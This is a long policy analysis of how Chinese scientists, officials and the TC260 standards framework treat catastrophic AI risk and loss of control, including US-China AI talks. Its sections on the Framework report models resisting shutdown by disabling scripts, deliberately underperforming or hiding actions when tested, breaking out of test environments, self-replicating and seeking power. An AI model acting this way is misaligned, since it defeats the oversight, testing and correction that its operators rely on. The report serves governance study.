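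The IDAIS meetings let the scientists make their case to officials in person. On the second day in Beijing, in March 2024, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS says that the officials expressed enthusiasm, but it does not name them, and organisers have reason to describe such a meeting warmly. The scientists also presented the Shanghai statement to senior officials in July 2025. Around that time Yao, Hinton and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, Chen said that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety. The account does not mention any particular risk.

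Zeng has also worked with the CAC through the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the conference with contributions from about 40 experts. They warned of threats to "even human survival" and described how people might lose control as AI approaches superintelligence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists staff from Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom, BAAI and CAICT among its contributors. The report puts the scientists' concerns in front of the agency that writes most of the binding rules, though it is not CAC policy.

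Some signatories already have ties to officials because they work for the state. Wei Kai runs the AI institute at CAICT and chairs the general working group of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued the companies' safety pledge. His colleague Hu Naying chairs a safety governance group in the alliance. Both signed the Shanghai statement seven months after the alliance issued its pledge, so their signatures cannot have led to the pledge, but they are well placed to shape later tests and pledges.

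### TC260's working group on AI safety

Scientists gained a more formal role in standards in March 2026, when TC260 announced a separate working group on AI safety, known as WG9. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work along with other subjects, such as quantum computing. WG9 has five leaders:

- Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory (chair)
- Zhang Zhen, CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team
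- Wei Kai, CAICT
- Sheng Xiaobao, Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei, China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

Wei is the only one of the five known to have signed an IDAIS statement. Three of the four vice-chairs come from bodies that deal with cybersecurity or policing, so the older meaning of *anquan* is well represented in the group Zhou leads. Concordia AI calls it the AI Safety Working Group, while SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists it under "AI Security". CNCERT's presence ties WG9 closely to the Framework, which CNCERT and TC260 released jointly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

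At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore ways of recognising each other's test results. TC260 published its priorities for 2026 four days later:

- grading AI applications by security level
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate people
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

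Work on agents and guardrails could cover some of what the IDAIS scientists fear, but none of the six headings mentions loss of control or weapons. Concordia AI interprets the headings as the most immediate drafting tasks and expects a broader plan to follow.

The group is also large. Its second meeting, in Shanghai in May, drew over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Zhou can push frontier risks up the agenda, but he probably cannot write his views into a standard. WG9 is not the only forum, either. In December 2024 MIIT announced a 41-member committee on AI standards, whose remit includes AI risk management. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) lists executives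 from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among its members.

### The go-betweens

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Endowment, Tse said that Chinese experts followed foreign safety work daily, while foreign experts often knew very little about China's. Concordia AI therefore published a survey of China's work in English in October 2023, which ran to more than 150 pages instead of the 50 or so he had expected. Before the Bletchley summit, Concordia AI argued publicly for inviting China, and Tse attended the summit. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng joined the writing team of Bengio's international report.

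Concordia AI also works with Chinese state institutions. In March 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, and in July 2025 it published a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two organisations tested 18 large models against the framework's warning signs and red lines for risks including self-replication and strategic deception. Concordia AI's forum at WAIC brings together officials' advisers and foreign scientists. According to Concordia AI, the 2026 speakers included Zhou, Xue and Bengio.

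Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which wants international cooperation to succeed and whose founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. Tse said the organisation consulted Chinese experts on its 2023 survey to make sure the text matched their understanding. This probably made the survey more accurate, but may also have made it more favourable to the people it describes. However, Concordia AI often points out where a Chinese policy is vague or has no one to implement it.

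Tsinghua's institutes are closer to the government. Xue heads the Institute for AI International Governance, and Fu Ying is its honorary chair. Many of its staff also work for CISS. Both institutes take part in track II diplomacy, talks in which people without official negotiating roles try out ideas that governments are not ready to discuss. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin lead or founded other Tsinghua institutes, so a foreign scientist who visits Tsinghua can meet four of the six people in the table.

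BAAI is a research institute funded by the Beijing city government and the science ministry. It develops large models and holds one of China's main AI conferences, which in 2023 and 2024 included forums on AI safety with foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell. People from BAAI signed the first three IDAIS statements, but nobody from the institute is on the Shanghai statement's list of signatories. The United States had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers, in March 2025. Elmgren and colleagues expected this to discourage contact, although the listing does not forbid non-commercial exchanges. It is unclear whether the listing explains BAAI's absence from the Shanghai statement.

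### Limits and disagreements

Scientists with this much access to the state also depend on it. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national aims. Elmgren and Guest cite research showing that the Party also has extensive control over staffing. When a Tsinghua dean warns in public that AI could wipe out humanity, the leadership presumably tolerates the warning but may not agree with it. It may simply find the dean useful abroad, because a scientist with a Turing Award can get China into discussions that would be closed to an official.

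The statements an institute's leaders sign can have little connection to its daily work. Months after BAAI's leaders signed the Beijing red lines, Elmgren and Guest found that FlagEval, the institute's platform for evaluating models, had no test for whether a model could escape human control. It did check whether models produced content that was "harmful to the national image" or slandered the Party.

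The government has also become more cautious about new AI rules, and many of the continuing academic debates about them seem to have little influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The signatories are also not the only Chinese experts with prominent positions. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed two Chinese members to its 40-member scientific panel on AI: Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Neither is on the first four IDAIS lists, and Concordia AI describes both as oriented towards applications and capacity-building. In 2024, however, Wang signed a different declaration urging global cooperation on AI safety risks.

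Gao Wen is the most prominent Chinese scientist to have publicly played down the urgency of AI safety. At WAIC in 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou called for a shift towards safety. He had not necessarily changed his mind since his 2021 paper, because a catastrophe can be likely eventually but still far away. But an official who heard only Gao would have less reason to act soon.

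A deeper disagreement is over whether AI must be conscious to escape control. The 2021 paper, which Huang Tiejun also co-wrote, repeatedly ties the problem of control to "autonomous consciousness" and says that the difficulty comes once AI surpasses people in every ability and becomes conscious. Bengio does not think that AI has to be conscious to escape control. The difference may be partly one of vocabulary, as Elmgren and Guest suggest. If the disagreement is real, it affects what a regulator should look for, since a model could learn to copy itself or deceive its testers long before anyone considered it conscious.

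Others disagree about particular remedies. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register open-source models above a certain capability level. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that open-source models do not urgently need regulation yet. They accept that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly and want a permanent centre to assess the risks.

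The hardest argument for the scientists to answer may be an old Party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." According to Sheehan, scholars and advisers often quote it when they discuss AI. An official who believes it can accept every warning in the joint statements and still put off registration, outside audits and safety cases, because each could slow Chinese developers down.

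## What have China's leaders said about catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese leaders have talked about controlling AI for years, but they have only recently named loss of control as a danger. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched an initiative that called for AI to stay under human control, without saying what might happen otherwise. In July 2026 he told an international audience of the need to "forestall loss of control", and four months later the Party's main theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. China's leaders have consistently put growth and the wide use of AI first, and none is known to have proposed slowing the development of frontier models.

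### General terms, 2023 and 2024

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls on governments to assess AI systems by level of risk, and on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also calls on countries to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing the technology. It does not mention extinction, AI that copies itself or any other route to catastrophe. The phrase about human control cannot have come from the first IDAIS statement, because that meeting opened near Oxford the same day. The phrase closely follows the science ministry's 2021 norms, but this time it had the backing of China's top leader.

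Two weeks later, China endorsed much stronger language at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, where Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented it. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They listed misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible causes, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But Britain had convened the summit, and China did not necessarily choose the wording it accepted.

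The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 called for "oversight systems" for AI safety but named no particular risk. Party leaders put this call in a passage on public security, which also covers food and drug safety, disaster response and biosecurity. They dealt with generative AI separately, in a passage on managing the internet. This placement suggests that they already regarded AI safety as more than content control.

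The Party then published a study guide to explain the decision to officials. The guide told them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". It said that AI affects the fate of all humanity and must therefore always be controllable, and it called for regulators to act before harm occurred. None of the later texts described below puts safety ahead of growth as strongly. But a study guide only teaches officials how to interpret a decision, and this one gave no agency new powers over frontier developers.

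### Monitoring, warning and emergency response, 2025

On 25 April 2025, Xi presided over a Politburo study session at which Zheng Nanning lectured. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges. He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not say what officials should monitor AI for. Most of the summary was about making China self-reliant in chips and software and using AI more widely.

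The three systems became a stock phrase. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper *Global Times*, notes that the State Council repeated the phrase in its guidelines for the AI+ initiative. Xi used it again in 2026. The phrase resembles the scientists' request for emergency preparedness, but Xi didn't mention a responsible authority or tripwires.

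Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, gave a general warning about AI when he opened the World AI Conference in July 2025. He acknowledged widespread concern about AI's risks and said that humanity should always control it. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) presented the speech as a warning, and Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) found it very similar to his speech of the year before.

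The conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has more substance. Its drafters described AI as a potential "international public good", in the translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is not quite what the Venice signatories meant when they called AI *safety* a global public good. The plan contains 13 proposals for international cooperation. On safety, the drafters called for:

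- risk assessments, with measures to match the risks found, and emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would recognise
- a global framework for exchanging information about threats
- more research money for safety, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and transparency
- ways to trace misuse
- technical safety guidelines for open-source communities

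Several of these provisions are close to what the scientists had requested, but weaker. The plan calls for more money for safety research but does not set a share of the budget, and it calls for tests but does not say that developers must pass them before releasing a model. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions does not include loss of control. The plan was also published under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and Concordia AI could find no agency responsible for carrying it out. Because the plan is non-binding, it belongs in the second grade of uptake.

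### Xi names loss of control, July 2026

Xi first warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies generally. On 17 July he applied the term to AI, in his first in-person appearance at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identified this as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The remark carries more weight because he made it in a public speech that state media published in full, whereas outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his fullest remarks on AI.

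Xi raises the subject of control twice in the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He asks countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he adds that governments must keep refining their measures against loss of control. He does not describe how people might lose control or what the consequences would be, and he never mentions extinction or catastrophe.

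The small change in wording from "controllable" (可控) to "loss of control" (失控) helps clarify what Xi meant. The older term could mean political control or a preference for Chinese technology, but "loss of control" describes an event and is hard to read as a remark about supply chains. Arcesati took it to mean AI systems going wrong, and thought "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in the models' design.

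She was less sure that Xi shared many AI safety researchers' fear that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. The day before the speech, the Party's theory journal had published an essay that pointed to a much broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gave more weight to where the remarks came in the speech. Leaders had usually left safety until the end of their speeches or mentioned it in a catch-all phrase, but Xi made it his second point of four, and he had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu noted that China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build products on.

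The conference's hosts were more specific than Xi in their closing document. Four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) deal mainly with security risks. The hosts repeated the formula on monitoring, warning and emergency response, and Xi's line about human control. They said that advances in frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading companies to "advance R&D with prudence", fit their models with guardrails and deploy them safely. They also said that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and do, and that their actions should be traceable. Finally, they wanted global crisis mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. The IDAIS scientists had made such misuse their main subject in London three months earlier.

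The word "prudence" is about as close as the Chinese hosts came to asking companies for restraint, and they did not say how to judge whether a company was being prudent. A chair's statement is also the host's account of a meeting, and other countries do not have to sign it.

### The *Qiushi* essay, November 2026

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. On 16 November 2026 it published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan first listed familiar problems, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It was "even more alarming", Qing Yuan wrote, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with what people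 expect, and risks to human survival might even emerge.

This is close to the scientists' own position. Like the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai, Qing Yuan treated the problem as one that had already begun. Qing Yuan also wrote that advanced agents now show continuous self-evolution, and that the limits of their abilities are hard to predict with traditional evaluations. "Intelligence explosion" usually means AI improving itself faster and faster, but some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The clauses about mismatched goals and human survival are unambiguous on either reading.

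The essay's authority is harder to judge. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan thinks no outlet of this standing has used stronger words about existential risk. But the essay is a signed article, not a Party decision, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part, including the survival warning, on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not regret publishing it. The warning is one sentence in a long essay mostly about gaps between rich and poor countries, fragmented institutions and American export controls.

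Qing Yuan's proposals are also mild compared with the danger the author described. Qing Yuan wanted "uncrossable" red lines for safety but did not specify any. Each country would choose its own model of regulation, which would rule out the international audits that the scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. Because governments distrust each other, Qing Yuan suggested that they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be good diplomacy, but it would postpone work on the risk to human survival.

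Between 2023 and 2026, the texts went from calling for controllable AI to naming loss of control as a risk, and *Qiushi* published a description of how it might happen. TC260 had already described such a scenario in the first version of the Framework in September 2024, almost two years before Xi used the term "loss of control" for AI in public. The proposed remedies changed much less. Xi's list in July 2026 was almost the same as his list in April 2025, and neither he nor Qing Yuan asked developers to register their most capable models or prove them safe.

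### Growth comes first

These speeches generally put development before governance. Geopolitechs (2025) summarised Li Qiang's three proposals at WAIC in 2025 as making AI widely accessible, innovating together and governing AI jointly, in that order. A year later Xi began with open source, innovation and economic growth, and called AI a "rare, historic opportunity". All his concrete offers were about development. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He made no comparable offer on frontier safety, such as money for research or a date for tests.

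His officials had similar priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NDRC published a collection of successful AI applications at the conference, along with a cooperation plan covering eight areas, one of which was security governance. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose main stated aim is to help poorer countries catch up.

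State media coverage had a similar emphasis. Less than a month after Xi's speech, Chen and Gu celebrated 600 million users of generative AI, core industries worth over 1 trillion yuan, and the use of AI by more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers. On safety, they quoted Zhu Xufeng, the dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, about content security and data security, which are older concerns of Chinese regulators. That passage did not mention loss of control. But they did cite a test of 38 models on 313 high-risk science and technology questions, which relates to dangerous knowledge.

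China is not the only country to put development first. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), found that development had become the central theme of AI policy worldwide and that governments had put less emphasis on security. The team noted that Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI safety institutes. Tanner and colleagues describe American federal policy as voluntary and "adoption-first". They also report that in the consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Putting development first does not have to mean ignoring the worst risks, since the Fudan team also wanted clear red lines on security.

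### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it was more specific than anything Xi has said about civilian AI. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026.

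China and the United States agreed to resume talks on AI when President Donald Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue but gave no agenda, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to have a wider agenda in mind when he urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

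Chinese policy experts had already said what they hoped for. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS thought a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She suggested technical exchanges on safety tests and a way to communicate about AI incidents, partly because one side might mistake a malfunction for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima agreement to other nuclear powers and add operational detail. Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned that China would not accept being absorbed into risk assessments defined by Washington alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. None of this was government policy, but it shows that serious discussion of loss of control had spread well beyond computer scientists.

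Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. Trump and Xi did not launch the dialogue until 24 September, when Xi visited the White House, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They left their technology rivalry unresolved. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel is similar to Xiao's proposal and to the scientists' request that states share warnings. If it works, it would be the most practical result of the talks so far.

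The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It is unclear whether the forum met by then. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing has not clearly adopted the term. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump proposes cooperation on "superintelligence" (超级智能), while Xi uses the ordinary word for AI. The dialogue's name is therefore probably weak evidence that Xi now worries about superintelligence.

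Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Americans described a more specific result. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Xinhua's account mentions neither military decisions nor guardrails, and neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xinhua reported that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The Lima agreement is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding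 until the two governments publish a shared text.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, shortly before the White House summit, the head of the American developer Anthropic called for slower AI development, and researchers at the company warned that powerful models could escape human control. Although Xi had raised the same danger in July, *Global Times* attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic. The newspaper is combative, and its view is not a formal reply from the government, but no more favorable response from Beijing is known.

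Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, treated American AI as a threat from a rival. He wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security across the board, as reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials who share his fear have reason to want better safeguards, but also to want Chinese models that can match the American ones. Suspicion in Beijing about a slowdown is also easy to understand, because it would have begun with American companies in the lead. Trump dismissed the warnings to protect that lead.

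Anthropic had also called for independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Two months later, despite the alarm in *Qiushi* about models escaping their constraints, Qing Yuan wanted governments to leave industry "reasonable room for experiment".

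## What does the AI Safety Governance Framework say, and how has it changed?

Xi Jinping has warned of loss of control over AI but has not described how it might happen. The standards committee TC260 gives much more detail in the Framework. It published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. All three are voluntary, but together they are probably the fullest official Chinese account of what could go wrong with AI.

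In 2024, the AI Safety Governance Framework treated AI's escape from human control as a future possibility and listed it last among the risks. Two years later, it described existing models that had refused to shut down.

### How the Framework works

The drafters have kept the same basic design, which has five parts:

- The principles set the general approach. The drafters give development and security equal weight, yet also make innovation the first priority.
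- The classification sorts the risks into groups and describes each one in a few lines.
- The technical countermeasures are steps for engineers, such as removing dangerous material from training data.
- The governance measures are mostly for governments and industry bodies. In version 1.0 they range from registering powerful systems to training safety specialists.
- The safety guidelines give practical advice to the people who build, run and use AI.

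Bias shows how the parts should fit together. Version 1.0 lists the risk that developers' prejudices or poor data will make a system discriminate. As a countermeasure, it proposes filtering the training data and checking the outputs. The guidelines then ask developers to assess their models for bias and improve how they sample data. Developers can tell from this what to do, but not how much bias is acceptable.

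TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) derives three classes of risk from three ways of looking at AI. As a technology, AI has inherent flaws in its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. As a tool, it creates application risks when people use it carelessly or maliciously. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects society, the environment and ethics. The framework calls these effects secondary, or derivative (衍生), risks, and includes among them the possibility that AI escapes human control.

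The classes are broad because *anquan* is a broad word. In both 2024 and 2026, the framework listed foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software as an inherent risk of AI. Its 2024 application risks also included threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare". The length of the list therefore doesn't measure concern about frontier AI.

### Version 1.0: weapons and the last of 26 risks

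TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers 26 risks, divided into inherent risks and application risks. In a passage on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, the framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns that people could use AI to build cyber weapons that find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of targets.

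The AI Safety Governance Framework proposes three countermeasures. Developers should keep sensitive data about weapons of mass destruction out of the training material. Providers should remove features that people might abuse and limit each service to what its users need. They should also get better at tracing how people use their AI systems, to prevent anyone from using them to make such weapons. The first measure is the most concrete, but the framework doesn't define sensitive data. Much of biology is useful to both vaccine researchers and weapon makers, so each developer would have to decide which data to exclude.

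The last of the framework's 26 risks is that AI becomes "uncontrollable in the future". The framework says AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Self-replication and power seeking are two of the red lines that the IDAIS scientists had drawn in Beijing six months earlier. But the framework lists this risk under ethics, after discrimination and changes in the traditional social order.

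Version 1.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in a passage on AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and transport, where it refers to a system that breaks down because someone has misused or attacked it. The number of times the phrase occurs is therefore a poor measure of how much the drafters worry about AI that resists its operators.

### Version 2.0: grades, open models and jobs

A year later, version 2.0 added a fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, to the four in version 1.0. It also introduced a class of derivative risks and a system for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards bodies, identifies the new risk class and the grading system as the most important changes.

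The grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The same language model might get a low grade when a shop uses it to write product descriptions and a much higher one when it helps to run a power grid. A very capable system could get a high grade even if it had no political reach, which is the test in the CAC's existing rules.

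*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework's grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own field. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train "malicious models" of their own. Version 1.0 had already included a warning similar to the first, that flaws in foundation models would be passed on to later ones. The second warning was new, and awkward for China, whose developers publish many of the world's best open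 models.

However, the framework's countermeasure addresses only the spread of security flaws, not deliberate misuse. It calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. This would do little to stop a criminal from retraining an open model to help with fraud, because the criminal isn't exploiting a flaw that spread by accident. Sheehan and Singer call the proposed remedy "unsatisfying", although they think it significant that the framework acknowledges the misuse at all.

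The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is much more direct about jobs than the 2024 version. The 2024 version said that AI was changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The 2025 version says that AI reduces the value of labour in production and causes "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warns that people who rely on AI could become less able to learn, do research and create on their own, and that users could become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate people.

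The passage on weapons became more specific about how knowledge of them might spread. The drafters warned that extremists and terrorists could get it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents while composing an answer. One countermeasure, worded the same as in version 1.0, is to keep sensitive data out of training. That would not stop a model from retrieving the same information, so developers would also have to control what their models can look up or what they will answer.

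The most important addition on loss of control may be the new appendix, which lists fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. It puts human control first, calling for a control system at the critical stages of an AI system so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". It also suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls to cut off a system quickly in "extreme situations".

The drafters also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks, which they had not done in version 1.0. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes this call and notes that the Framework covers two main routes to catastrophe: people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and AI evading its creators' control.

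### Version 3.0: models that resist their testers

The preface to the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework cites agents as the reason a new version was needed. It says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that its risks are spreading from computer networks into the physical world. It also says that AI has begun to speed up its own progress, as models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It warns that people should watch carefully whether the pace and direction of this progress will go beyond what they can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning had given a very similar warning at WAIC in July 2025.

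The principles are also broader than in 2024, when the framework promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. In version 3.0, the corresponding list includes threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The fifth principle repeats Xi's wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response, and on human control.

Version 3.0 repeats the call for research on guidelines for catastrophic risk, a year after the drafters first made it. They do not explain there what would count as catastrophic. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* uses a threshold that includes at least billions of dollars in damage, which matches the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition in California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53. The drafters could adopt a similar threshold rather than invent their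 own.

The clearest change is in the passage on inherent model risks. The drafters write that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may also deceive its testers, hide what it can do and refuse users' instructions. A box next to this passage describes three kinds of case, all based on industry reports:

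- Some models received an instruction to shut down and carried on working, after changing or disabling the script that would have stopped them.
- Some models recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done in order to get a better assessment.
- Some models used weaknesses in a test environment to break out of it and enter real systems outside, because this would raise their scores.

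The Framework does not name the models, developers or reports, so a reader cannot check how often this happened or under what conditions. It does say that, as a result, safety measures may stop working, models may evade human intervention, and safety tests become less reliable. The last of these affects much of the Framework, which relies heavily on testing.

The AI Safety Governance Framework also now describes differently how AI might get out of control. The 2024 version said that AI might become self-aware and then seek power. In the new passage on model risks, a model misbehaves because doing so helps it complete a task, whether or not it is conscious. This is much closer to Yoshua Bengio's position than to that of the Chinese scientists who tied the problem of control to "autonomous consciousness". Engineers can already look for such misbehavior, for example by observing whether a model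 disables a script, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness.

The framework applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. An agent with a legitimate task might cross a boundary, decide by itself to attack and carry out the attack, which in serious cases could cause widespread damage without warning. According to the framework, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and connected to outside networks in research and tests. It also predicts that AI will let unskilled people launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, while defences based on fixed rules fall behind.

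Much of the other new material is about agents and robots. The drafters list four kinds of risk from agents:

- misuse of the identities and permissions that people give them
- mistakes in reasoning and planning, including hijacked goals
- tampering with the tools they call on
- false or stolen memories

They then do the same for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. They worry, among other things, that one machine's failure could spread through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles. By far the longest of the three appendices is on managing the risks of agents, and it takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version. The other two cover grading and trustworthy AI.

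The AI Safety Governance Framework also became more even-handed about open models. It says that people can remove or weaken an open-source model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair all its copies at once. But it also criticises closed models, because the company that makes one sets its safety rules alone, and outsiders find those rules hard to inspect or audit.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
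|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Derivative risks added | The same three, with new sections on agents and embodied AI |
| Loss of control | Last of 26 risks, as a future danger | A principle of its own; first in the appendix on trustworthy AI | Also a model risk, with reported cases |
| Weapons | Non-experts could make them | Terrorists could retrieve the knowledge through AI | Not among the headings of the principles or main risk classes |
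| Grading | Proposed for AI systems | Five grades, three factors | The same three factors |
| Catastrophic risk | No general request | Call for consensus guidelines | Call repeated |
| New appendix | None | Trustworthy AI | Managing risks of agents |

### One danger, three versions

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model tries to copy itself to another server. The Framework should help the developer recognise the danger, respond to it and find out whom to tell.

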